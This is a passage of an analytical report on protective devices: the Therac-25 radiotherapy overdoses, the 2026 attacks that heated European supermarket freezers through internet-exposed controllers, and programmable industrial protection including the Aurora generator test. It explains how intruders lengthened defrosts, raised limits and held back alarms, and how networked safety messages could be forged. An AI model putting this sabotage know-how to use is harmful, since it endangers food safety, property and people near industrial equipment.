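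During those eight seconds the program was supposed to check for changes to the prescription and start again if it found one, but it checked only while a certain flag was set. The routine that waited for the magnets ran several times, once for each magnet, and a programming mistake cleared the flag at the end of the first run, so the program missed any later change. When the magnets were ready, the program checked whether the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, which was its test for whether the operator had finished. The cursor had been there before the correction, so the program went on to the next stage.

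If an operator corrected "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line of the screen within eight seconds, the machine set the turntable for electrons but the beam current for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program did not compare the turntable position with the beam settings.

The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Its operator had become faster with practice, so the machine's earlier record came partly from slower typing. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type. As an immediate physical remedy, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch contacts open.

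### The counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. Before a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a set-up test and added one to a counter each time. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check.

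In January 1987, an operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the command to set the machine for treatment, apparently just as the counter reached zero. The program turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path and neither a target nor spreading magnets in place. The patient should have received 86 rads in total. AECL's repair was to have the program set the counter to a fixed non-zero number on each pass instead of adding one to it.

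Leveson and Turner could not connect the other three overdoses to particular errors. They thought software had probably caused the Hamilton accident, and an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected the same error as at Yakima.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 his centre used for teaching had the same fault. He had noticed that whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that the blown fuses coincided with certain editing sequences, then traced them to the data-entry error that had killed the patients in Tyler.

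The same software error killed patients on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, where protective circuits kept the beam off and no patient was hurt. The strongest point in the circuits' favour is that they worked without anyone knowing the error existed. Each trip also tested the circuits, but a hundred trips without a failure would still leave the 95% upper confidence limit on their chance of failing each time at about 3 in 100.

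The circuits also hid the software's faults, as a cut-out can hide a stuck thermostat. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) points out that nobody reported the shutdowns to the people designing the Therac-25, and argues that the Therac-20's apparent lack of failures led people to treat its software as free of faults. The documents suggest this was less deliberate, because AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware until after the accidents that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. Probably nobody checked, then, whether the older machine's record applied to them.

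### The maker's safety analysis

In March 1983, AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident through the events that could combine to cause it, with a probability for each. The analysis assumed that testing on a simulator and use in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It also assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out. Finally, it assumed that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random interference, such as a stray particle changing a value in memory.

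The fault tree therefore had a box for the computer selecting the wrong energy, with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and another for the computer selecting the wrong type of beam, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. If the second figure was the probability per treatment, the chance of even one such mistake in 100,000 treatments should have been only about 1 in 2,500.

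AECL reassured people about the software mostly by pointing to how long it had been in use. The company told the FDA that it had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years". Its quality assurance manager put the testing at 2,700 hours, then told clinics that this meant hours of use. By the 3/T formula, 2,700 hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 900 hours. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) puts the Therac-25's record at about 50,000 flawless hours, while a proven-in-use claim at even the lowest safety integrity level needs 300,000.

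After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the turntable's switches. It changed the design so that the computer could still read the turntable's position if one switch failed, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. When the first injured patient at Yakima developed burns, staff considered an overdose but concluded, partly because of this figure, that the machine could not have malfunctioned. AECL also told them, wrongly, that it knew of no similar injuries.

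AECL had a new safety analysis done during the recall, and the final report appeared in 1988. The analysis used one general failure rate for all types of software error and justified the rate by the past performance of the Therac-25's software, which by then included the overdoses. A consultant who inspected the code could not reach high confidence in two functions, spreading the beam and selecting its energy. AECL added computer-independent interlocks for both.

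### Putting the hardware back

Others had asked for independent protection much earlier. In 1985, a consultant hired after the Hamilton accident recommended a sensor, separate from the computer, to verify the turntable's position. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for the same thing, but AECL did not comply. The Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock to check the beam current, which AECL called redundant.

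After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. It told AECL to advise clinics to stop routine treatment until the turntable had a hardware interlock. The final repairs included a position sensor on the turntable and a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse. The original software shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a patient to receive a lethal dose.

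AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the second Yakima overdose if AECL had installed them in time. This was the company's own judgement, and the changes included software as well as hardware. But a circuit that measures the beam should stop an overdose whether the counter error or the data-entry error causes it.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) complicates the case for hardware interlocks. It uses small mathematical models of both machines and of a nurse operating them. Both models were safe if the nurse followed the expected sequence. When the nurse could depart from it, the Therac-20 tolerated every departure that the Therac-25 did and more. The researchers then changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard until the turntable was in place, and the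 two machines became equally tolerant. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) finds the same weakness in the Therac-25, which tolerates repeated presses of the enter key but not a change of beam.

So software could have done the interlock's job here. But the model assumes that the new code works perfectly, and the researchers wrote that code to remove a fault others had already found. The nurse in the model also changes electrons to X-rays, the reverse of the correction made in Tyler.

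### Later assessments

In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) found that engineers still often replaced hardware backups and interlocks with software in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Where the hardware remained, software often controlled it. A relay that opens only on a software command would not have helped in Tyler. Leveson also found that engineers still trusted reused software too readily.

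Leveson had also spent thirty years working on or reading investigations of accidents involving software. In every case, somebody had used a probability calculation to convince decision makers that the accident could not occur. Leveson prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and rules out predicted probabilities. Before the programme, the navy lost a submarine about every three years. Leveson reports that it lost none covered by the programme in the following 54 years. Citing those years is itself an argument from a long record, though the programme checks the evidence for each submarine instead of relying on the record.

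Makers of radiotherapy machines seem to have learned the specific lesson of the Therac-25 accidents. *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026) is a debate about who should write hospital software. Moseley, a former student worker at AECL, recalls that after the accidents all manufacturers made beam monitoring and control independent of functions such as the user interface and communications. Park, arguing the other side, agreed that independent safety layers were necessary.

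### Limits of the comparison

Comparing the two machines gives evidence for both sides of the dispute about older safety records. The software's record on the Therac-20 was worthless as evidence about the Therac-25, because that record depended on hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. On the Therac-20, those interlocks did prevent harm from a software error that their designers had not foreseen.

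But these are only two products, and they differed in more than their interlocks. The Therac-25 had a new kind of accelerator, and its program was related to the Therac-20's but not identical. The data-entry error is the only fault that Leveson and Turner describe in both machines, so the direct comparison is limited to that fault.

Machines with the older kind of hardware had accidents too. *Possible leakage radiation during malfunctioning of a Sagittaire accelerator* (Woudstra, Huizenga and van de Poel, 1993) describes a patient in Rotterdam who developed severe skin reactions in 1988, during a period of frequent technical problems. AECL and CGR had based the Therac-20 on the Sagittaire. Another Sagittaire was involved in the accident at a hospital in Zaragoza, Spain, in December 1990, according to *Leçons tirées de l'accident d'un accélérateur linéaire de l'hôpital de Saragosse* (Arranz,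 2008). *Accidental overirradiation syndrome* (1993) reports that a malfunction there led to treatment at the highest beam energy over ten days. Interlocks can also fail, as one did on an accelerator in Poland in 2001 after a power cut, affecting five patients, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*.

Neither Therac was on a network, and nobody was trying to cause an overdose. Hager's experiment is the nearest thing to an attack in this history. The error had taken two years to appear in Tyler, but Hager could produce it at will after some practice, and a person sending keystrokes from another computer would not have needed the practice. The Therac-20's circuits would probably have prevented an overdose in that case too, since they didn't depend on the program, but nobody ever tried to get around them.

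## The attacks on supermarket refrigeration in 2026

Unlike the Therac machines, the refrigeration systems of many European supermarkets are connected to a network. In October and November 2026, intruders used that connection to warm the fridges and freezers of hundreds of stores. The stores threw away large amounts of food, and some had fires. To judge how well the older protective devices worked, it helps to know how a store keeps its food cold and which limits an intruder could change.

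### From the compressor to the web page

A supermarket's dozens of cabinets and cold rooms usually share several compressors in a plant room, which pump refrigerant to them through long pipes. In each cabinet, the refrigerant passes through a valve and evaporates in a finned coil, the evaporator, while a fan blows the cabinet's air across the fins. The pressure switches, relief valves and motor overload relays are mostly at the compressor end. They protect the machinery and the people near it, and they don't respond to the temperature of the food.

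Moisture from the store's air freezes onto a cabinet's cold evaporator coil. The frost insulates the fins and blocks the airflow, so the cabinet would slowly warm up if the frost stayed. The cabinet therefore defrosts a few times a day, which means the cooling stops and the coil warms until the ice has melted and drained away. A chilled cabinet can often defrost by stopping the refrigerant and leaving the fan running. A freezer needs added heat, either from electric heating rods in the coil or from hot gas, which is vapour that valves divert from the compressors straight through the evaporator.

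The heating normally stops when a sensor on the coil detects a set temperature, usually several degrees above freezing, by which point the ice should have melted. If the sensor fails or the coil never gets that warm, a time limit stops the heating. Some cabinets also have a thermal cut-out on the coil or the heater.

In older freezers, a motor-driven clock started and ended the defrost through mechanical contacts, and a person had to stand at the cabinet to change the clock's settings. Modern freezers use a case controller ("case" is the trade's word for a display cabinet), a small computer that reads the cabinet's sensors and switches the valve, fans and heaters. It stores the setpoint, the defrost schedule, the temperature that ends a defrost and the time limit as numbers in its memory.

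Each store usually has one supervisory controller, which connects to all the case controllers, collects their readings, sends alarms and can change their settings. One widely used model is the AK-SM 800A, made by the Danish company Danfoss. Its web page lets an administrator set temperature thresholds, adjust operating schedules, review past alarms and do remote maintenance, according to Zaltzman (2026) in *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*. Zaltzman works for Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty.

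Stores have good reasons to connect their refrigeration to the internet. In ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, lists round-the-clock monitoring across hundreds of stores, alerts before food spoils, lower energy costs and remote repairs. A connected store probably loses less food in an ordinary year than one that relies on staff to notice a warm freezer.

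### The October attack in France

The French attack happened overnight between Sunday 11 and Monday 12 October. Most accounts give one of those dates, but *Des cybercriminels ont dégelé les congélateurs de centaines de supermarchés*, on the French technology site Developpez, gives the night of 10 October. The intruders switched on defrosting remotely, according to RTL's *Mode dégivrage activé à distance, millions d'euros de pertes* (2026). In *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack*, the trade journalist Everitt (2026) describes refrigeration systems stuck in a continuous defrost cycle.

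Les Mousquetaires, which owns the Intermarché chain, said that fridges at around 150 of its stores had been at 50 °C for six hours, according to *Fires started, food spoiled after hackers heat supermarket fridges in France*, a first-day Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But *Intermarché et Super U* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reported that morning that at least one store had reached 50 °C and warned readers not to apply the figure to all of them. Intermarché's chief executive put the losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day.

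The number of stores grew as the chains checked their equipment.

| Chain | The Jerusalem Post and RTL, 12 October | Le Monde Informatique, 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| Intermarché | 150 to 200 | At least 300, including the Netto chain |
| Carrefour | 80 | Not listed |
| Coopérative U | Several dozen | Fewer than 100 |
| Monoprix | About 25 | About 30 |
| E.Leclerc | No reply | Several |

Adding Carrefour's 80 to the later figures gives roughly 500, which is also Everitt's estimate. By 9 November the figure was about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). An analyst at the French security company Sekoia said on the first day that the attack had also affected Spain, Portugal, Poland, Germany and Belgium, and ABC News later added the Netherlands.

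If each supermarket lost most of its refrigeration once in ten years, independently of the others, about three in every 10,000 stores would fail on an average night. Seven hundred failures in one night must have had a shared cause, which here was a small number of controller models that anyone could reach over the internet.

France may not have been the first target. About a dozen US military commissaries, the grocery stores on American bases, had lost food in late August after similar fridge problems. A cyberattack is the suspected cause there too (Johnson, 2026, *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators*).

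### The November attacks

Early on Monday 2 November, staff at stores in several countries found their freezers warm. The sales manager of an ICA supermarket in Stockholm told Reuters that the attack came at 2 a.m., that staff noticed it only hours later, and that "all our freezers reached 50 degrees". The Jerusalem Post's *Swedish, Belgian supermarket freezers, fridges targeted in cyberattack* also lists the Swedish chain Coop, at least one IKEA store, and stores of Ahold Delhaize and Colruyt in Belgium and Luxembourg. Colruyt reported that five of its Spar shops were affected. In Ireland, the wholesaler Musgrave reported 13 affected SuperValu stores and took some chilled and frozen products off sale.

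The lists of countries differ slightly. ABC News named Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg, Ireland, Italy and Estonia, and reported an attack on a butcher's shop in Athens. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (Hale, 2026) leaves out Italy and adds Finland and the Netherlands. One week later, *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) put the November total at more than 100 establishments across Europe.

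In the same week, somebody attacked refrigerators at the French national blood service. ABC News reported that staff moved some of the blood to other cold storage and that the attempt did not damage blood products or samples. It did not say whether an alarm, a person or a security system gave the warning.

### Who the authorities blame

France blames Iran for the October attack. On 9 November the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, attributed it to a group called Shahid Kaveh, which it described as a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, opened a judicial investigation and said her office was seeking international arrest warrants.

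Outsiders cannot easily check the published evidence. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found internet addresses linked to devices in Iran and words in Farsi in the traces the intruders left, and judged the methods consistent with the group's earlier campaigns. A careful impostor could have planted some of this, but the French government rarely blames another state publicly for a cyberattack, and it presumably has evidence it hasn't released. Iran's mission to the United Nations did not answer questions from Satter and Stargardter, who note that Iran routinely denies such operations.

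The French attribution does not cover the attack on the blood service, and it is weak evidence about who attacked supermarkets elsewhere in November. Katrien Eggers, of Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity, said on the day that nobody knew who was responsible and that it "may never be determined". Reuters could not establish whether the same attacker carried out both waves. The methods were simple enough that an imitator could have copied them from the October news reports.

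### How the intruders got in

Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told a French Senate committee on 21 October that the attack had used no advanced technique. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*, he said that anyone could reach the controllers directly from the internet, with no firewall, and that only weak passwords protected their administration pages. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likewise said that the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords", which the maker sets at the factory and expects the customer to change.

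Danfoss told Everitt that most of the affected controllers were either discontinued products or current ones with outdated firmware. It had phased out the AK-SC355 in 2016 and declared the AK-SM800 end-of-life in 2021, and neither gets security updates any more. The AK-SM 800A is still supported, but the affected units were running old versions of its software. On 13 October, Marchive (2026) reported in *Coup de chaud sur la chaîne du froid* that the attack also seemed to extend to Dixell, a brand of the American company Copeland. Johnson lists Copeland's XWEB EVO among four supervision systems known to have been involved in the French attack.

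Refrigeration plant can last for decades, but makers stop supporting the software on its controllers much sooner. A store still using an AK-SC355 in 2026 had kept it for ten years after Danfoss phased it out. If the controller had kept food cold all that time, its owner could point to a good record, and nothing in the machine had changed when an attack ended that record. The concern about firmware earlier in this report was that each update weakens the evidence about what a machine will do. The code on these controllers had stayed the same, but more people could reach it and they knew more about it.

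Some of that knowledge was public. On 9 August 2026, two months before the French attack, Claroty published Zaltzman's research on the AK-SM 800A. Its researchers had found several flaws, including a hidden login that bypassed the normal password check and another that let an outsider run commands on the device. They had also searched public catalogues of internet-connected devices and found 2,765 exposed management pages. Danfoss had fixed the flaws in firmware released in August 2025, according to the trade site Cooling Post, so stores had more than a year to install the update before the French attack. Copeland and the American firm Trane, which makes controllers for whole buildings, also fixed flaws that Claroty had found, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*.

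It is uncertain whether the intruders used these published flaws. Some analysts had suggested they did, but Strubel dismissed the idea before the Senate committee. The British minister for cybersecurity, Liz Lloyd, said that the French attack "was a result of exploitation of known vulnerabilities", but then gave weak passwords as the example. A password that every customer receives, or that anyone can work out, is a known vulnerability in the everyday sense, so Lloyd and Strubel may have been describing the same thing.

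On 13 November the security company VulnCheck described another 14 flaws, all in Copeland's XWEB EVO. Each would give an intruder full control, and attackers were already using at least two. Copeland has fixed them in supported versions, but older systems can still be taken over. In the same week Max Günther, a researcher at the company XBOW, put fake refrigeration controllers online, presented as the equipment of an invented pizza chain. Strangers were probing them within a day, and one seems to have logged in and thawed the virtual pizzas. Because these strangers had already read the news, the trial is a better guide to the risk after October than before it.

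### Why the defrost did not stop

Setting a freezer to 50 °C only makes the controller stop cooling, so the cabinet warms towards the temperature of the store, perhaps 20 °C. Warming it further requires a heat source, and the only strong one in most cabinets is the defrost system.

*Plan to Halt Refrigeration Cyberattacks* (Hale, 2026), citing Le Monde, reports that the intruders lengthened defrosts from one hour to eight, which delayed the built-in alarms. Controllers commonly hold back the high-temperature alarm during a defrost, because the cabinet is meant to warm a little then.

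Suppose a freezer cabinet has 3 kilowatts of defrost heaters and 5 kilograms of frost on its coil. Melting a kilogram of ice takes 334 kilojoules, so the heaters produce enough heat to melt all the frost in a little over nine minutes, though in practice some of the heat goes into the metal and the air. Over six hours they produce about 65 megajoules, while warming 200 kilograms of frozen meat from −18 °C and thawing it takes roughly 54. Defrost heaters of ordinary size could therefore ruin the contents of a cabinet if they were left on overnight.

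The time limit did not help because it was a setting that the intruders could change. The coil sensor must also have failed to end the defrosts, since a coil that stops heating a few degrees above freezing cannot bring a cabinet to 50 °C. The intruders most likely also raised the temperature at which the sensor ended the defrost, although no official has described this step. The same round figure of 50 °C was reported at Intermarché and in two Swedish supermarkets, and ABC News reports that the fridges in one of those had been "set to" that temperature. Perhaps 50 °C was the highest value that the software accepted.

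Both limits would have passed a single-fault test. If a tester disconnects the coil sensor, the time limit ends the defrost, and if the tester disables the timer, the sensor ends it. This protects against worn or broken parts, as the designers intended. But both limits are stored in the same memory and can be changed from the same web page, so an intruder who reaches that page can change both and silence the alarm in one visit. Leveson's objection applies here: replacing physical devices with software removes the independence that safety calculations rely on.

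The rules on software changes would probably not have covered these attacks. Under the IEC's note, testers should repeat tests when the software of a protective circuit changes, and the CPSC's definition of hazardization refers to changes in operational code. If Strubel is right, the intruders logged in and changed settings, and the firmware ran as written.

### How the fires began

The Paris prosecutor's office mentioned fires in its first statement, on 12 October. A photograph caption in The Jerusalem Post mentions fires at "several stores". Satter and Stargardter write that intruders turned the temperature up so high that some refrigerators caught fire, but they give no source for this. Fire investigators' findings do not appear to be public, nor does a count of the fires or an account of which part ignited.

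Air at 50 °C is not hot enough to start a fire. Paper and most plastics ignite only at several hundred degrees, so something in those cabinets became far hotter than the air around it. A fire investigator would consider several possible heat sources.

One is the heater itself. Defrost rods are designed to run hot, and the ice and moving air normally keep them from overheating. If the ice has gone, and the fan has stopped or fallen packaging blocks the airflow, a rod can scorch whatever touches it. A thermal cut-out should prevent this, but it would not have done so if it was missing, had welded shut after opening and closing many times, or was too far from the hot spot to respond.

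Wiring is another candidate, and a cut-out on the coil does not protect it. Heater circuits normally carry their full current for well under an hour at a time. A loose terminal or worn relay contact may survive that for years, then overheat when the current runs for eight hours. Controllers normally stagger defrosts so that only a few cabinets heat at once, so heating a whole store together puts a much larger load on shared cables. Fuses and breakers should cut off a cable that carries too much current, but a bad connection can burn at a current too low to trip them.

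A third possibility is that water from hundreds of kilograms of thawing food and ice overwhelms the drains and reaches electrical parts. A store that defrosts with hot gas has no electric rods in the coil, so a fire there would point to the wiring, the water or the plant room.

These explanations have different consequences for the wider dispute. If the fires started in cabinets without cut-outs, the older method was sound but not fully applied in those products. If they started in cabinets whose cut-outs welded shut, the cut-outs had to operate more times than their record covered, as could happen in a fan heater that bad code holds on. A fire in a terminal would mean that the testers had assumed short defrosts and that only the software kept them short.

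Many more cabinets overheated than burned. If each of Intermarché's 150 stores had 40 cabinets with electric defrost, 6,000 heaters ran for six hours, and if "several" means five stores with one fire each, about one cabinet in 1,200 caught fire. A ratio like that is some reassurance about the older protections, though the figures for cabinets and fires are guesses. The cabinets that didn't burn prove little about cut-outs, because nobody has reported how many opened. A cabinet might have stayed at 50 °C because its cut-out kept switching the heater off, or because the heat leaking into the store balanced the heater's output at that temperature. In the second case, a cut-out set at 80 °C would not have opened.

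Retailers and refrigeration contractors could settle much of this by examining the parts that technicians removed after the October attack, if anyone kept them. A technician can see whether a thermal fuse has opened, and a bench test can show whether a self-resetting cut-out still works. These parts are unusually good evidence because the attack placed more simultaneous demands on cabinet protection than any laboratory is likely to arrange.

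After the November attacks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a fact sheet that lists "fire hazards" among the possible physical effects of such attacks, along with lost stock and changes to the equipment's service life, according to Climate Control News' *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (2026). The quoted passage does not explain how a fire would start.

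### Electrically safe and full of spoiled food

Most of the damage was spoiled food, not fire damage. Electrical standards for refrigerators mainly prevent shock, fire and injury, and a cabinet at 50 °C may be well within all their limits. But six hours at that temperature makes food unsafe, because harmful bacteria multiply between roughly fridge temperature and 60 °C. Ice cream is ruined long before bacterial growth matters. Les Mousquetaires said it had thrown out all the affected food.

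A thermal cut-out protects against fire but does very little to keep food frozen. If every heater in an affected store had had a perfect cut-out that opened after ten minutes, the rods would have caused no fires. But the controller would still have been in defrost, with the refrigerant valve closed, and the freezers would have slowly thawed at room temperature. Power off is the right safe state for a hot element, but protecting the food requires restarting the cooling, which the cut-out's metal disc cannot do.

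George Boubas, a butcher in Athens, told Greek television that someone had raised the temperature of a refrigeration unit to 150 °C. Employees who start at 4 a.m. noticed the problem, and a technician took two hours to regain control of the settings. The meat was unaffected.

Air at 150 °C would have cooked the meat, so 150 was almost certainly the setpoint or a number on a display, not the temperature inside. The unit probably just stopped cooling. If it held 200 kilograms of meat at 2 °C and heat leaked in at 200 watts, the meat would warm by only about one degree an hour. Boubas did not say when the intrusion began, so the employees may have arrived soon after it. On this reading, the meat survived by luck, because nobody switched on a heater and the employees started work early, and its survival is no evidence that a protective device acted.

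The contrast between 150 °C in Athens and 50 °C in Stockholm shows why such attacks should not be ranked by the temperature on the screen. The damage to food depends on whether the intruder can turn on heating, how long the heating lasts, how much cold the stock has stored, and when a person next opens the door. In Stockholm, staff found the damage hours after the attack. An alarm that relies on the case controller's own sensor and settings is of little use against someone who can change those settings.

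Independent protection for food would therefore differ from a cut-out. Hale describes a system, sold by the network company RAD, that adds its own wireless sensors and gateway so that staff get a warning even if an intruder has tampered with the refrigeration system's alarms. The description comes from a vendor's announcement, made two weeks after the French attack, which reports no trial. The FDA applied the same principle of independence to the Therac-25 when it asked for a turntable sensor separate from the computer. A cheap battery thermometer with its own telephone connection would follow it too. Such a device only warns, though, so somebody must still be willing to drive to the store at 2 a.m.

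Boubas and his staff switched off the Wi-Fi to their refrigeration units. ANSSI similarly advised French supermarkets to disconnect their Danfoss controllers from the internet or, failing that, to filter the connection very strictly. Case controllers can generally run a cabinet without a network, so disconnecting them doesn't stop the cooling. But the store no longer has remote alarms or remote repairs, and if it stays disconnected for years, it will lose some food in ordinary breakdowns that an alarm would have caught.

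### AI-assisted hacking and simple methods

Some officials connected the attacks with artificial intelligence. Eggers was worried by the growing number of incidents, partly because of AI, and said that "AI can now be used to successfully exploit these weaknesses", especially by sophisticated attackers. Eggers was speaking generally about computer systems and did not claim that AI had played a part in the supermarket attacks.

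The published findings do not indicate that the attacks required advanced techniques. Strubel found none, and Horne found default passwords. Nicole Carignan, of the security company Darktrace, said, "Nobody broke into these refrigeration systems with a zero-day", meaning a flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Public catalogues already listed the exposed controllers, and a simple program could have tried the same password on each one. Someone did have to work out which settings would keep a defrost going on several makers' equipment, but an experienced refrigeration technician or a patient reader of the manuals would know them.

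An AI system could have helped with any of these steps without leaving a sign that investigators would recognise, so the evidence does not rule it out either. AI matters more for the controllers that the intruders did not reach. Once passwords are changed and updates installed, an attacker has to find new flaws in obscure firmware, which used to take scarce skill and a lot of time. If AI makes that work much easier, attackers may start to target refrigeration controllers that never justified a week of an expert's time. The VulnCheck disclosure described 14 serious flaws in a single product, which suggests that such firmware has many more to be found.

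### Whether basic security would have been enough

On the published evidence, basic security would have prevented most of these attacks. A controller behind a firewall, with a password its owner had chosen, would not have let in an intruder trying default logins from abroad. ANSSI has published a guide to securing industrial systems since 2014, and its fundamental rule is never to expose them directly to the internet. *Piratage de systèmes de gestion du froid* (Marchive, 2026) calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. Danfoss says it had long advised customers to update their systems and replace old ones.

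Both sides of the wider dispute can cite these attacks. Defenders of the older safety record can argue that the refrigeration engineering did not fail. Somebody left the controllers exposed to the internet, and removing that exposure returns the cabinets to roughly the conditions in which they were safe before. The 700 stores were also a small part of the 10,000 total, and many of the other 9,300 presumably have similar cabinets that are better protected from the internet, or don't use the affected controllers.

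The other side can answer that the safety argument for a freezer now includes a firewall, and that no one tested or certified that part. The advice had been public for twelve years, yet thousands of controllers were still exposed in the summer of 2026. Responsibility is spread among the maker, the retailer, the store owner and the maintenance company that wanted remote access. After the attack, the French retail federation demanded "full transparency" from Danfoss, while Danfoss pointed to outdated firmware. ANSSI can warn and advise supermarkets, but it cannot dictate how they connect their refrigeration. A protection that depends on thousands of owners following advice will always have gaps, and an attacker can search the whole internet for them in an afternoon. The cut-out in a fan heater, by contrast, does not depend on the owner following advice.

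Makers can close some of these gaps at the factory. Danfoss now turns on strict security by default in version 4 and later of the AK-SM 800A's software, a change it links to new European cybersecurity law. This helps stores that install the new version, but not those with an AK-SC355, which gets no updates.

Even with better passwords, a faulty update, a technician's typing error or an intruder with a stolen password could give a cabinet an eight-hour defrost. A designer could set a maximum defrost time in the case controller that the supervisory controller cannot raise, or fit a bimetal switch on the coil that cuts the heaters at 20 °C regardless of the software's commands. The switch would be cheap and would work in a store without a firewall. It would have kept the cabinets from reaching 50 °C and probably prevented any fires that began at the heater rods. Saving the food as well would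 require the case controller to resume cooling on its own once the heating stopped.

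## Motors, generators and plants whose protective devices are programmable

A bimetal switch can protect a freezer coil, but a power-station generator or a chemical plant needs protection that measures several quantities at once and acts within a fraction of a second. Manufacturers now build most of that protection with software, so an intruder who reaches the machine's controls may also be able to change the protective device.

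### How the protection became programmable

Large motors need overload protection for the same reason small ones do, but they and the machines around them have other hazards. A steam turbine that suddenly loses its electrical load speeds up within seconds. The stress in a spinning rotor rises with the square of its speed, so a rotor running 10% too fast is under 21% more stress. A worn bearing causes vibration, usually some time before it breaks.

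A generator must also be in step with the grid before it is connected. Their voltages rise and fall 50 or 60 times a second, and the peaks must coincide when the breaker closes. If the generator is out of step by 10 degrees, or 1/36 of a cycle, the voltage across the open breaker is 17% of normal. At half a cycle it is 200%, and closing the breaker drives a huge current through the windings and jerks the rotor into step. A synchronism-check relay keeps the breaker open until the difference is small.

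| Hazard | Older protective device | Programmable successor |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated windings | Bonded metal strip that the motor's current warms | Digital relay that calculates the windings' temperature |
| Overspeed | Spring-loaded bolt in the shaft, which flies outward and trips the steam valves | Three speed sensors, and a controller that acts when two agree |
| Vibration | Switch that a strong jolt opens | Sensors on the bearings, with limits stored in software |
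| Connecting out of step | Synchronism-check relay with moving parts | One function among many in a digital relay |
| Excess pressure or temperature in a plant | Switches wired to a panel of relays | Safety controller running a program |

Newer digital relays test themselves continuously and raise an alarm when something is wrong, whereas a mechanical relay can seize without anyone knowing until it has to act. Digital relays also record what happened, which helps engineers learn from faults.

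A safety instrumented system is a plant's separate shutdown equipment, with its own sensors, controller and valves. ABB's *Your Best Safety Shape Ever* (2013), an advertising supplement from the Swiss-Swedish engineering company, dates the first programmable versions to the 1970s and 1980s. It estimated that about two-thirds of the systems in use in 2013 predated the IEC's functional safety standards. Owners of those older systems had to justify them with the proven-in-use argument.

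### Safe torque off

Many motors get their power through a drive, an electronic unit that sets their speed. The drive turns the mains supply into direct current, then switches transistors on and off rapidly to produce alternating current at the frequency the user wants. The motor's speed follows that frequency. If the switching stops, the drive can't keep the motor turning.

Safe torque off is a drive function that stops a motor from producing torque by blocking the signals to the drive's transistors. In the hard-wired form, two separate wires each carry a low voltage to the drive, and the transistors can switch only while both voltages are present. An emergency-stop button or a guard switch interrupts both. In the simplest designs, no software lies between the button and the transistors, so nothing an intruder writes to the drive's processor can restart the motor while the button is pressed.

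In the networked form, a safety controller sends the command as data, often over the cable that also carries the speed setpoint. Each message includes a sequence number, an identifier and a checksum calculated from the message's contents. If a message arrives late, damaged or out of order, the drive removes the torque. In Automation World's *Is Integrated Safety Acceptable Now?*, Dan Klein of the component maker Turck argues that a separate network is unnecessary as long as the safety function is maintained.

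Checksums catch random errors very well, but someone who knows the rule for calculating them can produce a valid one for a forged message. A networked stop therefore needs security measures that a hard-wired stop does not.

With either form, a motor that is already spinning coasts until friction or a brake slows it. Neither form makes the terminals safe to touch. Both must also be triggered, so if an intruder sets a drive to a damaging speed, the hard-wired function helps only if a person or an independent sensor breaks the circuit.

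### Aurora: a relay that worked for the attacker

In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, deliberately wrecked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator in what became known as the Aurora test. They did it by changing the commands that a digital protective relay sent to a breaker. According to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, they opened the breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it out of step several times, until the mechanical stress damaged the generator. A video released that year shows the machine shuddering and then smoking.

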